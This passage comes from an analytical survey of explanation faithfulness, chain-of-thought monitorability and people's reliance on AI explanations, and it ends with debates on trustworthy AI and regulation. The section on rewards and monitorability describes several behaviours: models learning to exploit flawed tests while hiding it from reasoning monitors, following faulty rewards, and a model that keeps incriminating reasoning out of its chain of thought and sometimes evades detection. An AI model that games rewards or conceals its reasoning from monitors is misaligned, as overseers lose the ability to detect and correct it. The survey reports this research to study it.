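Models trained to name one word also did better when they could name several, and improved somewhat on tasks outside their training. After training on sentiment, the larger model's score rose by 7.2 points on inference and 4.4 on news topics. Training in the other two styles mostly did not carry over to new tasks. But on sentiment, training a model to name one word also improved its explanations in the other two styles, which suggests that it had learned something about its own answers and not just a format.

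### Rewarding disclosure

Developers can also reward a model for disclosing what changed its answer. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) give a model hints and reward reasoning that lets a second model predict how the first would answer without them. The training raised the second model's score at detecting the influence of hints by about 35 points, but the gains didn't carry over to hints that argued against an answer instead of for one.

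Hase and Potts don't try to stop the model from following hints. A model trained this way may defer to the professor as often as before, as long as its reasoning makes this clear. This training could therefore make a model more faithful without making it more robust.

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, rewarded two 8-billion-parameter models for mentioning an inserted text if it had changed the answer, and for leaving it out if it hadn't. The inserted text was either a random word, such as "smilingly", or an opinion, such as a teacher's belief in a wrong answer. The models explained their answers after giving them.

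The measure of success was the correlation between influence and mention. Suppose 50 of 100 insertions change the answer, and the model mentions 40 of those 50 and 10 of the other 50. The correlation is

(40 × 40 − 10 × 10) / √(50 × 50 × 50 × 50) = 0.6

A model that mentions everything or nothing gets no credit. The table gives the correlations before and after training, on test items from the datasets used in training and on two other datasets:

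| Model and inserted text | Training datasets | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, random word | 0.05 → 0.54 | −0.07 → 0.07 |
| Qwen, random word | 0.21 → 0.40 | 0.07 → 0.09 |
| Llama, opinion | 0.04 → 0.66 | 0.01 → 0.25 |
| Qwen, opinion | 0.06 → 0.61 | 0.05 → 0.69 |

Only Qwen's training on opinions transferred well to other datasets, and the training on random words hardly transferred, although Cheah and colleagues call the transfer consistent. Their results table lists a correlation of 0.178 for Llama's transfer from opinions to random words, but they describe it as transfer from random words to opinions, so their suggestion that the model learned a general rule is doubtful.

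The gains are also hard to interpret because a program detected mentions by searching each explanation for forms of the inserted word. In one example, "smilingly" changed Qwen's answer, and the untrained model explained that the second sentence "introduces the idea of smiling", but the program counted this as no mention. In another, "tutorially" changed the answer, and a trained model earned the reward by repeating the word without giving it as the reason. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning to repeat unusual words.

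Cheah and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how training changed performance on the tasks. They didn't test robustness either, so it is unknown whether the gains in disclosure came with losses in performance or robustness. Doi and colleagues' results are a good reason not to assume that there were no such losses.

### When rewards make reasoning less informative

Rewarding reasoning for looking good can make it a less accurate account of what the model does. Suppose a model can earn a reward of 1 by writing code that exploits a flawed test, while honest attempts earn 0.6 on average. The developer deducts 0.5 whenever the reasoning mentions the exploit. Exploiting the test openly now earns 0.5, less than an honest attempt, but exploiting it without mentioning it still earns 1. Training can therefore teach the model to stop mentioning the exploit while it continues to use it.

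In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied how to monitor reasoning models. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list this work among several studies that trained models against a monitor, another model that reads the reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. These studies found that such training can lower monitorability, which is how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the reasoning. Reasoning can be monitorable without being fully faithful, since it can leave out a great deal and still reveal what a monitor is looking for.

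Yan and Hewitt found that reasoning can become uninformative even when nobody rewards or penalizes its content. They trained three models with rewards that contradicted the instructions. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, but the models earned rewards for exceeding it. In the other tasks, they earned rewards for favouring one company's chatbot over another's, or for writing code that passed some tests but failed others.

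Models trained with faulty rewards learned to do what earned the reward in 87% of cases on average, compared with 5% for models trained with correct rewards. But the models trained with faulty rewards mostly still reasoned about the instructions. Some reasoned about staying within the word limit and then wrote up to three times as much. A monitor that read the question and the reasoning flagged only 18% of the cases in which the model had followed the faulty reward.

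The experiment shows that the model's reasoning was a poor guide to its behaviour, but not that the behaviour would go unnoticed. The monitor didn't see the response, and anyone who did could have counted the words. Ordinary errors in rewards are probably also less extreme than rewarding a model for breaking an explicit rule.

A partial remedy was to have another model describe what the reward seemed to favour, and to add this description to the training prompts. Monitorability then rose by 24 or 42 points, depending on the measure, and the models' reasoning began to mention the faulty reward. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) likewise reports that further training can restore monitorability that other kinds of training have damaged, and improve it in undamaged models.

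### A more robust but less monitorable model

In 2025, reasoning in leading models still looked fairly informative. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) measured whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contained everything needed to reach the answer, and several leading models scored high on both.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, describes a less favourable trend. Astra is more resistant than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules) and to instructions planted in the material it reads. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. But Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely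 to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI concludes that developers also need ways to audit models that don't depend on reading their reasoning.

The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card, which describes the decrease in monitorability as "substantial" and reports it at most output lengths. Shorter responses alone therefore probably don't explain the decrease.

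Astra thus became both more robust and less monitorable, but comparing two models can't establish that one change caused the other. OpenAI changed much more than its robustness training. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that passes information through the same layers repeatedly, so a model can do more computation without writing anything down. The safety experts it interviewed didn't necessarily blame this design for making Astra harder to monitor, but they feared that other companies would take it further, until models reasoned without any steps that people could read.

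## Studies of people who rely on explained answers

People often judge an answer by its explanation, so an explanation can change their decisions whether or not it is faithful. It might expose a mistake or make it more convincing. Sun distinguishes an explanation's utility, meaning whether it helps people achieve their goal, from its plausibility and faithfulness. To measure utility, researchers give people a model's answers with and without explanations and record which answers they accept.

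### Accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones

Appropriate reliance means accepting a model's right answers and rejecting its wrong ones. Accepting a wrong answer is called overreliance.

Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A person makes the final decision on each question, and rejecting the model's answer means choosing the opposite one. These invented figures show what could happen if explanations made errors more persuasive:

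| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 70 | 74 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 8 | 16 |
| All answers accepted | 78 | 90 |
| Right final decisions | 70 + 12 = 82 | 74 + 4 = 78 |

With explanations, the person accepts 12 more answers, but 8 of those are wrong. Joint accuracy falls from 82% to 78%, below the model's accuracy alone.

The result depends on how accurate the model is. If the model is right with probability *p*, and explanations raise the acceptance of right answers by *a* and of wrong answers by *b*, then

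change in joint accuracy = *p* · *a* − (1 − *p*) · *b*

In the example, this is 0.8 × 0.05 − 0.2 × 0.40 = −0.04. If the model were right 95% of the time and *a* and *b* stayed the same, the explanations would raise joint accuracy by almost 3 points. But the person would then do even better by accepting every answer without reading the explanations.

### More agreement without better judgement

Many early studies reported that people made better decisions when a model explained its recommendations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that the models in these studies were much more accurate than the people. In one study on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the model 87.0%, and people with the model's help 74.6%. Anything that makes people agree with such a model more often tends to improve their accuracy,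 even if they can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the model did about equally well. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer questions from a law school admission test. The model was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law school questions. Some people worked alone, some saw the model's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. The explanations for reviews highlighted influential words or phrases. For the law school questions, one of the researchers prepared short arguments as explanations.

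On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% when they saw the model's answer and confidence, and 88% when highlights also explained the answer. Adding explanations to the answer and confidence didn't significantly improve people's accuracy in any of the three tasks. On beer reviews and law school questions, explaining the model's chosen answer tended to help people when the model was right and hurt them when it was wrong.

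Book reviews were an exception, as explanations improved people's performance by 5% when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest this was because most people could already spot the model's mistakes on these reviews. They also tried explaining both possible answers whenever the model's confidence was low. People then agreed with those low-confidence answers less often, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly.

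*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test with written explanations from a language model. The researchers gave 308 US adults eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question had two possible answers, and the model's answer was wrong half the time. The researchers varied whether the model's response included an explanation and whether it included links to three sources. The table gives the percentage of participants' final answers that were right, and its last row averages the other two.

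| Model's answer | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 67.2 | 78.2 | 73.4 | 79.9 |
| Wrong | 21.8 | 17.2 | 31.8 | 23.1 |
| Average | 44.5 | 47.7 | 52.6 | 51.5 |

When there were no sources, explanations raised people's accuracy by 11.0 points if the model was right and lowered it by 4.6 points if the model was wrong. The 4.6-point drop could be due to chance, since its standard error is about 3 points if the responses are independent. But when there were sources, explanations also lowered accuracy by 8.7 points if the model was wrong, so they probably increased overreliance.

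Explanations still raised average accuracy slightly without sources, because they helped with right answers more than they hurt with wrong ones. Greater overreliance therefore doesn't always make decisions worse overall. When sources were present, explanations lowered average accuracy by 1.1 points. By the formula above, they would raise it if the model were right more than about 57% of the time, assuming people responded the same way to a more accurate model.

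Kim and colleagues chose these unusually misleading questions because fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered them correctly. Even without explanations or sources, participants agreed with 78.2% of the model's wrong answers and only 67.2% of its right ones. Explanations might have different effects on questions where people's first guesses are usually right.

### Evidence that people can check

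When answers had no explanations, adding sources lowered people's agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2% and raised their agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 73.4%. The links were real and led to relevant, mostly accurate pages. Fake or irrelevant links could instead increase agreement with wrong answers by making them look well supported.

Most participants, 189 of the 308, never opened a source. When the model was wrong, people who opened one gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open any. This may be partly because careful people are more likely to open sources. Most people who opened a source still accepted the wrong answer.

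People read much more of the evidence when it was on the same page as the answer. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 crowd workers to assess a model's verdicts on eight factual claims. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Everyone saw how certain the model was and could click to read the two documents it had used. One group saw no explanation, another saw an explanation of the verdict, and a third saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty, such as a conflict between the documents. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

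| | No explanation | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Difference in points | 37.3 | 36.6 | 39.3 |
| Participants who opened all documents | 83% | 57% | 55% |

The groups didn't differ significantly in how often they used the verdicts, and explanations hardly changed how well people distinguished right verdicts from wrong ones. But people with explanations read fewer of the documents. The explanations apparently replaced some of that reading without making decisions measurably worse, which could help someone with many claims to check. The study could still have missed an effect of a few points.

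Warren and colleagues suggest that access to the evidence kept the explanations from causing overreliance. This is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it because every group had access to the evidence. Sun's thesis on varied explanations uses the same experiment to test how explanations and evidence help people check a model's verdicts.

### Contradictions and reasoning steps

An explanation can expose an error by contradicting the answer. In Kim and colleagues' study, this happened in three of the 12 explanations of wrong answers. According to one response, more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave, about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, make the share only about half.

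Participants agreed with 83.3% of the wrong answers that had consistent explanations, 73.2% of those with no explanation, and 69.7% of those whose explanations contained a contradiction. A contradiction therefore did little more than cancel the persuasive effect of an explanation. The researchers didn't insert the contradictions themselves, so the three questions where they appeared may also have differed from the others in ways that affected the result.

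Experts might be better at checking an explanation of a difficult answer. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from short descriptions and scans. One group had no help. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its five most likely diagnoses with short justifications, or its diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

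Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate. They scored 12.2 percentage points higher than the group without help and 7.2 points higher than the group that saw only a diagnosis (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). This is the strongest result in favour of explanations among these experiments.

But some of that advantage may come from better diagnoses. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. The step-by-step format still had an advantage after adjusting for this difference, but the advantage was no longer significant when Spitzer and colleagues compared only the cases in which GPT-4's diagnoses and explanations were equally right or wrong in every format.

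Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors, but their figures for wrong diagnoses don't support this well. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed 30.4% of the diagnoses with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% of those with little or no explanation. They did much worse with the list of five diagnoses, following its wrong first choice at least 63% of the time. The reasoning therefore probably helped mainly when GPT-4 was right.

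Highlighting parts of an image has produced smaller gains. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw a model's prediction, and to 88.5% when highlights showed which parts of the scan had influenced the prediction. The second increase wasn't statistically significant.

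Some evidence suggests that an explanation can help even when both the person and the model start out wrong. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* studied how people without medical training understand radiology reports. It found cases where people's wrong judgements shifted towards the right answer when they saw explanations of the model's wrong predictions. The explanations may have led people to reconsider their own first judgement as well as the model's.

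### Trust in explanations of wrong answers

An attacker might use an explanation to make a wrong answer convincing. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, asked 205 people to rate their trust in a model's answers from 1 to 7. Each person saw 10 right answers and 30 wrong ones, all with supporting explanations written by a language model. The researchers varied the explanations' reasoning, evidence, tone and presentation.

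Participants also gave the main basis for each rating. In about 65% of cases, they chose the explanation. Average trust in these cases was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When people relied on what they already knew, the averages were 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones.

Fan and colleagues say people reported nearly identical trust in misleading and sound explanations, but this holds only for the ratings that people based on the explanation. Across all ratings, average trust was about 0.4 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

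The difference also depended on the question's difficulty and subject. On easy questions, people's average trust rating was 3.69 for wrong answers and 4.98 for right ones. On hard questions, they trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones. They also trusted wrong answers more in biology and medicine (5.10, compared with 4.76 for right answers), but in mathematics and logic they trusted right answers more (4.98, compared with 3.95 for wrong answers). Plausible explanations therefore seem more dangerous when people can't easily check the answer.

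The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a misleading explanation, because every right answer came with an explanation meant to be sound and every wrong answer came with one meant to make it convincing. To measure how much harm the explanations did, researchers would also need to show people the same wrong answers without explanations. Kim and colleagues did this and measured which answers people chose.

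Fan and colleagues measured trust only by questionnaire, and questionnaire answers are a limited guide to behaviour. In Warren and colleagues' study, people who reported more trust also used the model's verdicts more often, but differences in trust accounted for only about 18% of the variation in use. An average trust rating of 4.5 for a wrong answer is therefore weak evidence of how many people would act on it.

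### What the helpful cases have in common

Explanations and evidence seem most useful when people can check them against something other than the model's own claims. People can read a source, use what they already know, or redo a calculation, such as dividing 213 million by 430 million, although the numbers might be wrong. Reasoning steps help only if the reader can check each one.

Checking also has to be easier than solving the problem from scratch. Warren and colleagues put the documents next to the verdict, and 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. Kim and colleagues provided links to other websites, and people opened at least one link in only about 26% of the cases where links were available. The tasks differed in other ways, but convenience probably explains part of the gap. A citation that nobody opens may only make an answer look more credible. In Fan and colleagues'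 study, participants generally placed more trust in explanations that cited research or statistics.

An unfaithful explanation can still help people catch a wrong answer. Readers can spot the mistake about Brazil from the population figures, whether or not the model used them to reach its answer. Faithfulness matters in cases like the defendant's postcode, but even a faithful explanation helps only if the reader recognizes the problem.

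### Biased models with and without explanations

A randomized trial with 457 US clinicians tested whether explanations could help them recognize a model's bias. The clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from their records and chest X-rays. Each clinician saw predictions from both a standard model and a deliberately biased one. Half of them also saw explanations that highlighted parts of the X-ray. Their accuracy without any model was 73.0%, and it changed by these numbers of points:

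| | Predictions only | Predictions with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that clinicians did much worse with a biased model than with no model, even when explanations showed that the model was using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The explanations recovered an estimated 2.3 points of accuracy (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may have helped somewhat or not at all. Showing people that a model uses a spurious cue is evidently not enough if they don't recognize the cue or don't act on it.

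This trial comes closest to varying a model's robustness and its explanations separately, because it varied both the model's bias and whether it gave explanations. But the researchers made one model biased on purpose, and didn't test whether training a model to explain itself had changed its robustness. None of the other experiments varied the two separately either. A direct test would give people a more robust and a less robust model, each with and without explanations, and include inputs that attackers had altered or that contained misleading spurious cues. It could then measure whether people lose more from using a less robust model than they gain from its explanations.

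Existing studies are also a limited guide to everyday use. Most participants were paid crowd workers doing short tasks. Bansal and colleagues' participants took about 17 seconds per review, and Kim and colleagues' took about a minute per question. The models were much weaker than current ones, and in several experiments at least half of their answers were wrong. People may check explanations less carefully when a model is nearly always right, and these experiments were too short to measure how people's habits change over months of use.

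## What a trustworthy model should be judged on

People disagree about whether to trust a model because it performs well or because they can understand it. The dispute is older than current language models, and much of it concerns medicine and lending, where a wrong answer can do serious harm.

### Judging a model by its results

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London argued for judging medical AI by its results. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilize mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. London argues that patients care more about whether something works than about whether their doctor knows why. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) quotes his conclusion that a blanket preference for simpler models, with no assurance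 of extra benefits to patients, is "simply a lethal prejudice".

A model that is two percentage points more accurate than another gives 20 more correct diagnoses per 1,000 patients. The less accurate model's explanations would have to prevent at least 20 mistakes to make up for this.

Hatherley and colleagues object that an accurate model doesn't automatically benefit patients. A doctor has to interpret its output and decide whether to use it. Experts often reject a program's advice even when following it would give better results, especially if they have seen it make a mistake or find it opaque. Suppose that doctors alone are right 85% of the time. An opaque model is right 95% of the time, but doctors follow it in only 60% of cases. A more understandable model is right 92% of the time, and doctors follow it in 90% of cases. If the cases they choose are typical, the results are

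- opaque model: 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 85% = 91.0%
- understandable model: 0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 85% = 91.3%

London's side can reasonably reply that we should measure what happens to patients. A trial comparing patients' health with and without the model would include the patients whose doctors ignored good advice. The objection therefore shows that laboratory accuracy isn't enough on its own, but we can still judge models by their results. The advantage of an understandable model also has to be shown, because in most of the user studies explanations did little to help people reject wrong answers.

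The comparison with aspirin has a different weakness. Aspirin is the same chemical in every hospital, but a model may rely on a spurious cue that exists only in the hospitals that supplied its training data. A successful trial in one hospital is therefore weaker evidence that the model will work in another. Anyone who judges models by results has to test them in many settings, including some where cues from the training data point to the wrong answer.

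### Reliable processes

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, give a more general defence of trusting what nobody can fully inspect. Their subject is computer simulations, which run through far more steps than a person could check. If a belief were justified only when someone could check every step behind it, nobody would be justified in believing the results of a large simulation.

Their solution adapts process reliabilism, a theory of knowledge associated with the philosopher Alvin Goldman. On this theory, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In Goldman's example, a good cup of espresso is more likely to be followed by another if it came from a reliable machine than if an unreliable one made it by luck. Similarly, scientists are justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation usually gives trustworthy ones.

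Goldman's theory doesn't require anyone to know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek add that a researcher who claims reliability must give reasons, and they list four sources of such reasons:

- Verification checks that the program correctly solves the mathematical model behind it, and validation compares its results with measurements of the real world.
- Robustness analysis checks whether several differently built models give the same result.
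- The simulation and its methods have a record of successes and failures.
- Experts can judge the simulation, although this is weak evidence on its own.

Durán later extended the theory to algorithms more broadly. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms* (2021) applies it to medical AI and argues that reliability can justify trust without transparency.

Not all of this works as well for language models. A simulation has equations that the program is supposed to solve, but nobody has written equations for the right answer to an NLI pair, so there is much less to verify. Agreement between models is also weaker evidence when they learned from the same data. The four models McCoy and colleagues tested mostly failed on the same misleading sentence pairs, so their agreement would have been no reason to trust them. Validation still works, but only for inputs that resemble the tests.

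Even perfect test results leave some uncertainty. If a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. After 10,000 tests, the rate could still be 0.03%, or 30 failures in 100,000 uses. This limit assumes that real use resembles the tests, and attackers will try to find inputs that don't.

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, object that reliability also depends on the computer's user. They discuss a rescue robot that labels an object "door, 100%". A novice may take this as certain, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more cautious. The same output can therefore lead to reliable beliefs in one user and unreliable beliefs in another. They also argue that the required success rate depends on the stakes, so a robot that maps radiation for the police must succeed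 much more often than one whose mistakes are harmless.

Most users can't assess reliability themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to do it. Certifiers would need to know the system's main components, the developers' design choices and the problems the developers expect. Some transparency is therefore necessary even if trust rests on reliability. This amends the theory without refuting it, because certifiers don't need an explanation of each answer to use this information.

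### Interpretable models instead of explanations

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that developers should stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes decisions and instead build models that people can understand directly, such as short lists of rules. *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Crook, Schlüter and Speith, 2023) sets out her argument in detail. She holds that explanations produced after training are unfaithful, incomplete and usually unhelpful. She also denies that an understandable model has to be less accurate, and if she is right, patients need not choose between accuracy and understanding.

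Her most general reason concerns what she calls the Rashomon set, all the models that perform almost as well as the best one. If this set is large, she expects it to include at least one simple model, so a developer who looks hard enough should find a model that is both accurate and understandable.

Crook and colleagues reply that nobody has shown that the set is usually large, or that a large set must contain a simple model. Even if a simple model exists, it may take too long to find, since even an optimal decision tree is very hard to compute. Rules also stop being understandable when there are thousands of them. In image recognition and language, decades of work with hand-designed features never matched neural networks, which suggests that these tasks depend on patterns too complex for simple models.

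They propose a trade-off between performance, explainability and development time. More time may improve both performance and explainability, but with a fixed deadline developers may have to give up some of one for the other. They say a fair comparison would give equal time to people who build interpretable models and people who study opaque ones. They also think Rudin is too pessimistic about explaining finished models, because some methods that use a model's internal structure have passed basic tests of faithfulness.

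The critique is convincing for language tasks, but less so for lending decisions. Hatherley and colleagues note that Rudin's claim applies particularly to structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of incomes and debts. A developer should at least try a simple model on such data before choosing an opaque one.

Rudin's position gives little support to self-rationalizing models. A language model that writes an explanation of its answer is no easier to inspect, and someone has to check the explanation too. Select-then-predict models come closer to what she wants, because a reader knows which words the predictor received, though not how it used them.

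Inspecting a model can also lead to the wrong conclusion about whether to trust it, because that depends on what the model is used for. In a well-known case, researchers noticed that models predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma than for other pneumonia patients. Patients with asthma did die less often, because hospitals gave them intensive care early. Using the model to decide who could safely go home would have endangered these patients, but its prediction was correct for a hospital estimating deaths under its existing practice.

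### Trusting a model to do something in particular

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) argues that trusting a system always means trusting it to keep a particular "contract", which can be any stated behaviour. A user might trust a model to be accurate on ordinary film reviews, to resist planted instructions or to ignore an applicant's postcode. A model can be trustworthy under one of these contracts and not the others, so a claim that it is trustworthy needs to specify the contract.

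They call trust warranted if it comes from the system's ability to keep the contract. If a person trusts an accurate model because it writes confidently, the trust is unwarranted, even though the person is right about the model. The test is to make the model worse and see whether trust falls.

Suppose 80% of users trust a model that is right 90% of the time, and researchers secretly replace it with one that writes in the same style but is right only 60% of the time. If 78% of users trust the replacement, their trust depended mostly on something other than accuracy. If only 40% do, accuracy or something closely connected with it probably had a large influence on their trust.

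On this account, trust in a model is warranted when people can follow its reasoning and recognize it as sound, or when they rely on good evidence of how it behaves, such as test results. An explanation lets people judge the model's reasoning only if it is faithful. A persuasive but unfaithful explanation can raise trust without making the model more capable, and that added trust is unwarranted.

Nobody can list every behaviour that matters in advance. A company may test whether an agent deletes files without permission but never think to test whether it emails them to a stranger. Understanding a model might reveal a danger that the contract doesn't cover, which is a good reason to value faithful explanations even for models that pass every test, but unfaithful explanations don't help with this. Developers can also write broader contracts, such as a ban on any action the user hasn't authorized,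 although broad rules are harder to test.

### Three models in three jobs

Three imaginary models differ in how robust they are and how they explain their answers. The unexplained model is robust but gives no reasons. The brittle model gives faithful explanations that people can follow, but it makes many more mistakes when conditions change. The persuasive model is as robust in tests as the unexplained one, but its convincing explanations don't reflect how it reached its answers.

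**Loan decisions.** An applicant who is refused a loan needs to know why, to correct errors or challenge an unfair reason. The persuasive model is the worst choice here because its respectable-sounding explanations could mislead both applicants and the bank's auditors. For example, an explanation might advise an applicant to earn more when the decision depended on their postcode. The unexplained model at least gives no false advice. The bank can test it for discrimination by changing only the postcode and counting how many decisions change, but this doesn't give an applicant the reason for their refusal.

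The brittle model is the best of the three if the bank can verify its inputs, for instance by checking incomes against payslips, and if the economy hasn't changed much since training. It would be a poor choice if it read applicants' letters, because applicants could learn which phrases got loans approved. A small interpretable model might be better than all three, since loan data are the kind for which Rudin's argument is most plausible.

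**Diagnosis with a doctor checking.** Here the result depends on the model and on which answers the doctor accepts. The table uses invented figures for a model judging whether a patient has a certain disease. Final accuracy counts the right answers the doctor accepts and the wrong ones the doctor rejects. "Changed conditions" could mean a new type of scanner.

| | Unexplained | Brittle | Persuasive |
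|---|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy, ordinary conditions | 92% | 90% | 92% |
| Model's accuracy, changed conditions | 88% | 70% | 88% |
| Right answers accepted | 97% | 97% | 99% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 70% | 40% | 90% |
| Final accuracy, ordinary conditions | 91.6% | 93.3% | 91.9% |
| Final accuracy, changed conditions | 89.0% | 85.9% | 88.3% |

The brittle model gives the best results in ordinary conditions, because the doctor catches more of its errors, but the unexplained model gives the best results in changed conditions. On these figures, the hospital should prefer the brittle model if conditions have changed for fewer than about 35% of its patients.

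That conclusion assumes that explanations help a lot. Even in ordinary conditions, the brittle model beats the unexplained one only if its explanations reduce the share of wrong answers that doctors accept from 70% to below about 57%. The trial with biased chest X-ray models found a much smaller effect, if any. A hospital should choose the unexplained model unless it has evidence that explanations help its own doctors enough to meet that threshold.

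In ordinary conditions, doctors are slightly more accurate with the persuasive model than with the unexplained one, because its explanations stop them from rejecting some right answers. A hospital that looked only at final accuracy could mistake the doctors' greater agreement with the model for better checking of its answers.

**An unsupervised agent.** Suppose an agent reads web pages and acts on what it finds, without anyone approving each step. Explanations can't prevent a mistake if no one reads them in time. Strangers can also plant instructions in the pages, so the brittle model is unsuitable, however good its explanations are. The unexplained model is the best of the three, but it is suitable only for tasks where the agent has limited permissions and people can undo its mistakes.

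The persuasive model would act as well as the other model, at least in tests. It becomes more dangerous when someone relies on its explanations, for example when a company gives it wider access because its reasoning looks sound. If the company ignored the explanations, the two models would be equally safe. Unfaithful explanations cause harm when people or programs rely on them, so a developer who can't make explanations faithful can still reduce the harm by not presenting them as the model's reasons.

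### Assessing the qualities together

No single ranking of the three models works for all three jobs. Cresswell similarly argues that researchers must assess the different qualities of trustworthy AI in general together. He considered five: fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and the ability to express uncertainty. For each of the ten pairs, he found examples of work on one quality harming the other, and for nearly every pair he found examples in both directions.

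A study of only robustness and explanations would miss some of these interactions. Explanations can be less faithful for some groups of people than for others, so one group may get worse reasons even if the decisions are fair. Adversarial training can lower a model's confidence even on unaltered inputs. Explaining a low-confidence answer can also make it seem more certain than it is.

Cresswell advises developers to rank the relevant qualities before they build a system, choose a measure for each, and repeat all the measurements after every change. He considers the objection that accuracy should come first, because nobody benefits from a fair and robust model that gives useless answers. He replies that a model is useful only once someone deploys it, and that laws on fairness and privacy may prevent its deployment.

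A harder complaint to answer is that measuring everything doesn't settle which model to choose. Cresswell leaves that choice to the developers, users and affected people in each case. This makes sense because the loan and agent cases require different priorities, and a single trust score would hide that difference.

Sanderson, Douglas and Lu (2023), in *Implementing Responsible AI*, warn that developers may resolve a conflict between principles carelessly, by letting one dominate. They also report that protecting a model against attacks may raise its accuracy when training data are scarce and is likely to lower it when data are plentiful. They attribute this to the protection acting as regularization, which a model with plenty of data doesn't need. Ross and colleagues found a similar pattern for inference, where explanations tended to help with little data and harm with more. Whether two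 goals conflict can therefore depend on the size of the training set.

### What NIST and the EU ask for

The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, is voluntary guidance. It lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI:

- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
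- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

Robustness comes under the first of these and resistance to attack under the third, so a good explanation can't make up for a failure in either. NIST also warns that handling each characteristic separately won't make a system trustworthy. It says organizations may have to choose between accuracy and interpretability, but doesn't tell them how.

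The EU's AI Act is binding law, and it places duties on systems that it classifies as high-risk, such as those that assess whether people are creditworthy. Three of its articles matter most here:

| Article | What it requires | Who benefits directly |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Enough transparency for organizations to interpret the system's output and use it properly, with instructions that state its accuracy and limits | The organization using the system |
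| 15 | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including protection against inputs designed to cause errors | Everyone the system affects |
| 86 | A clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in certain significant decisions and of the main elements of the decision | The person affected |

The duties in Articles 13 and 15 do not apply yet. In July 2026, the EU postponed the duties for high-risk AI to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026).

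The Act therefore treats explanation and robustness as separate duties, and a bank can't meet one by doing well on the other. But none of the three articles sets a numerical standard for faithfulness. Article 86 requires an explanation of the decision, which may also involve staff and company policy, rather than a full account of the model's calculations. An applicant given a plausible but false reason would find it very hard to tell. Certifiers like those Schmidt and Blatt propose could test for this by changing the factor named in the explanation and checking whether the decision changes.

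### Safety cases

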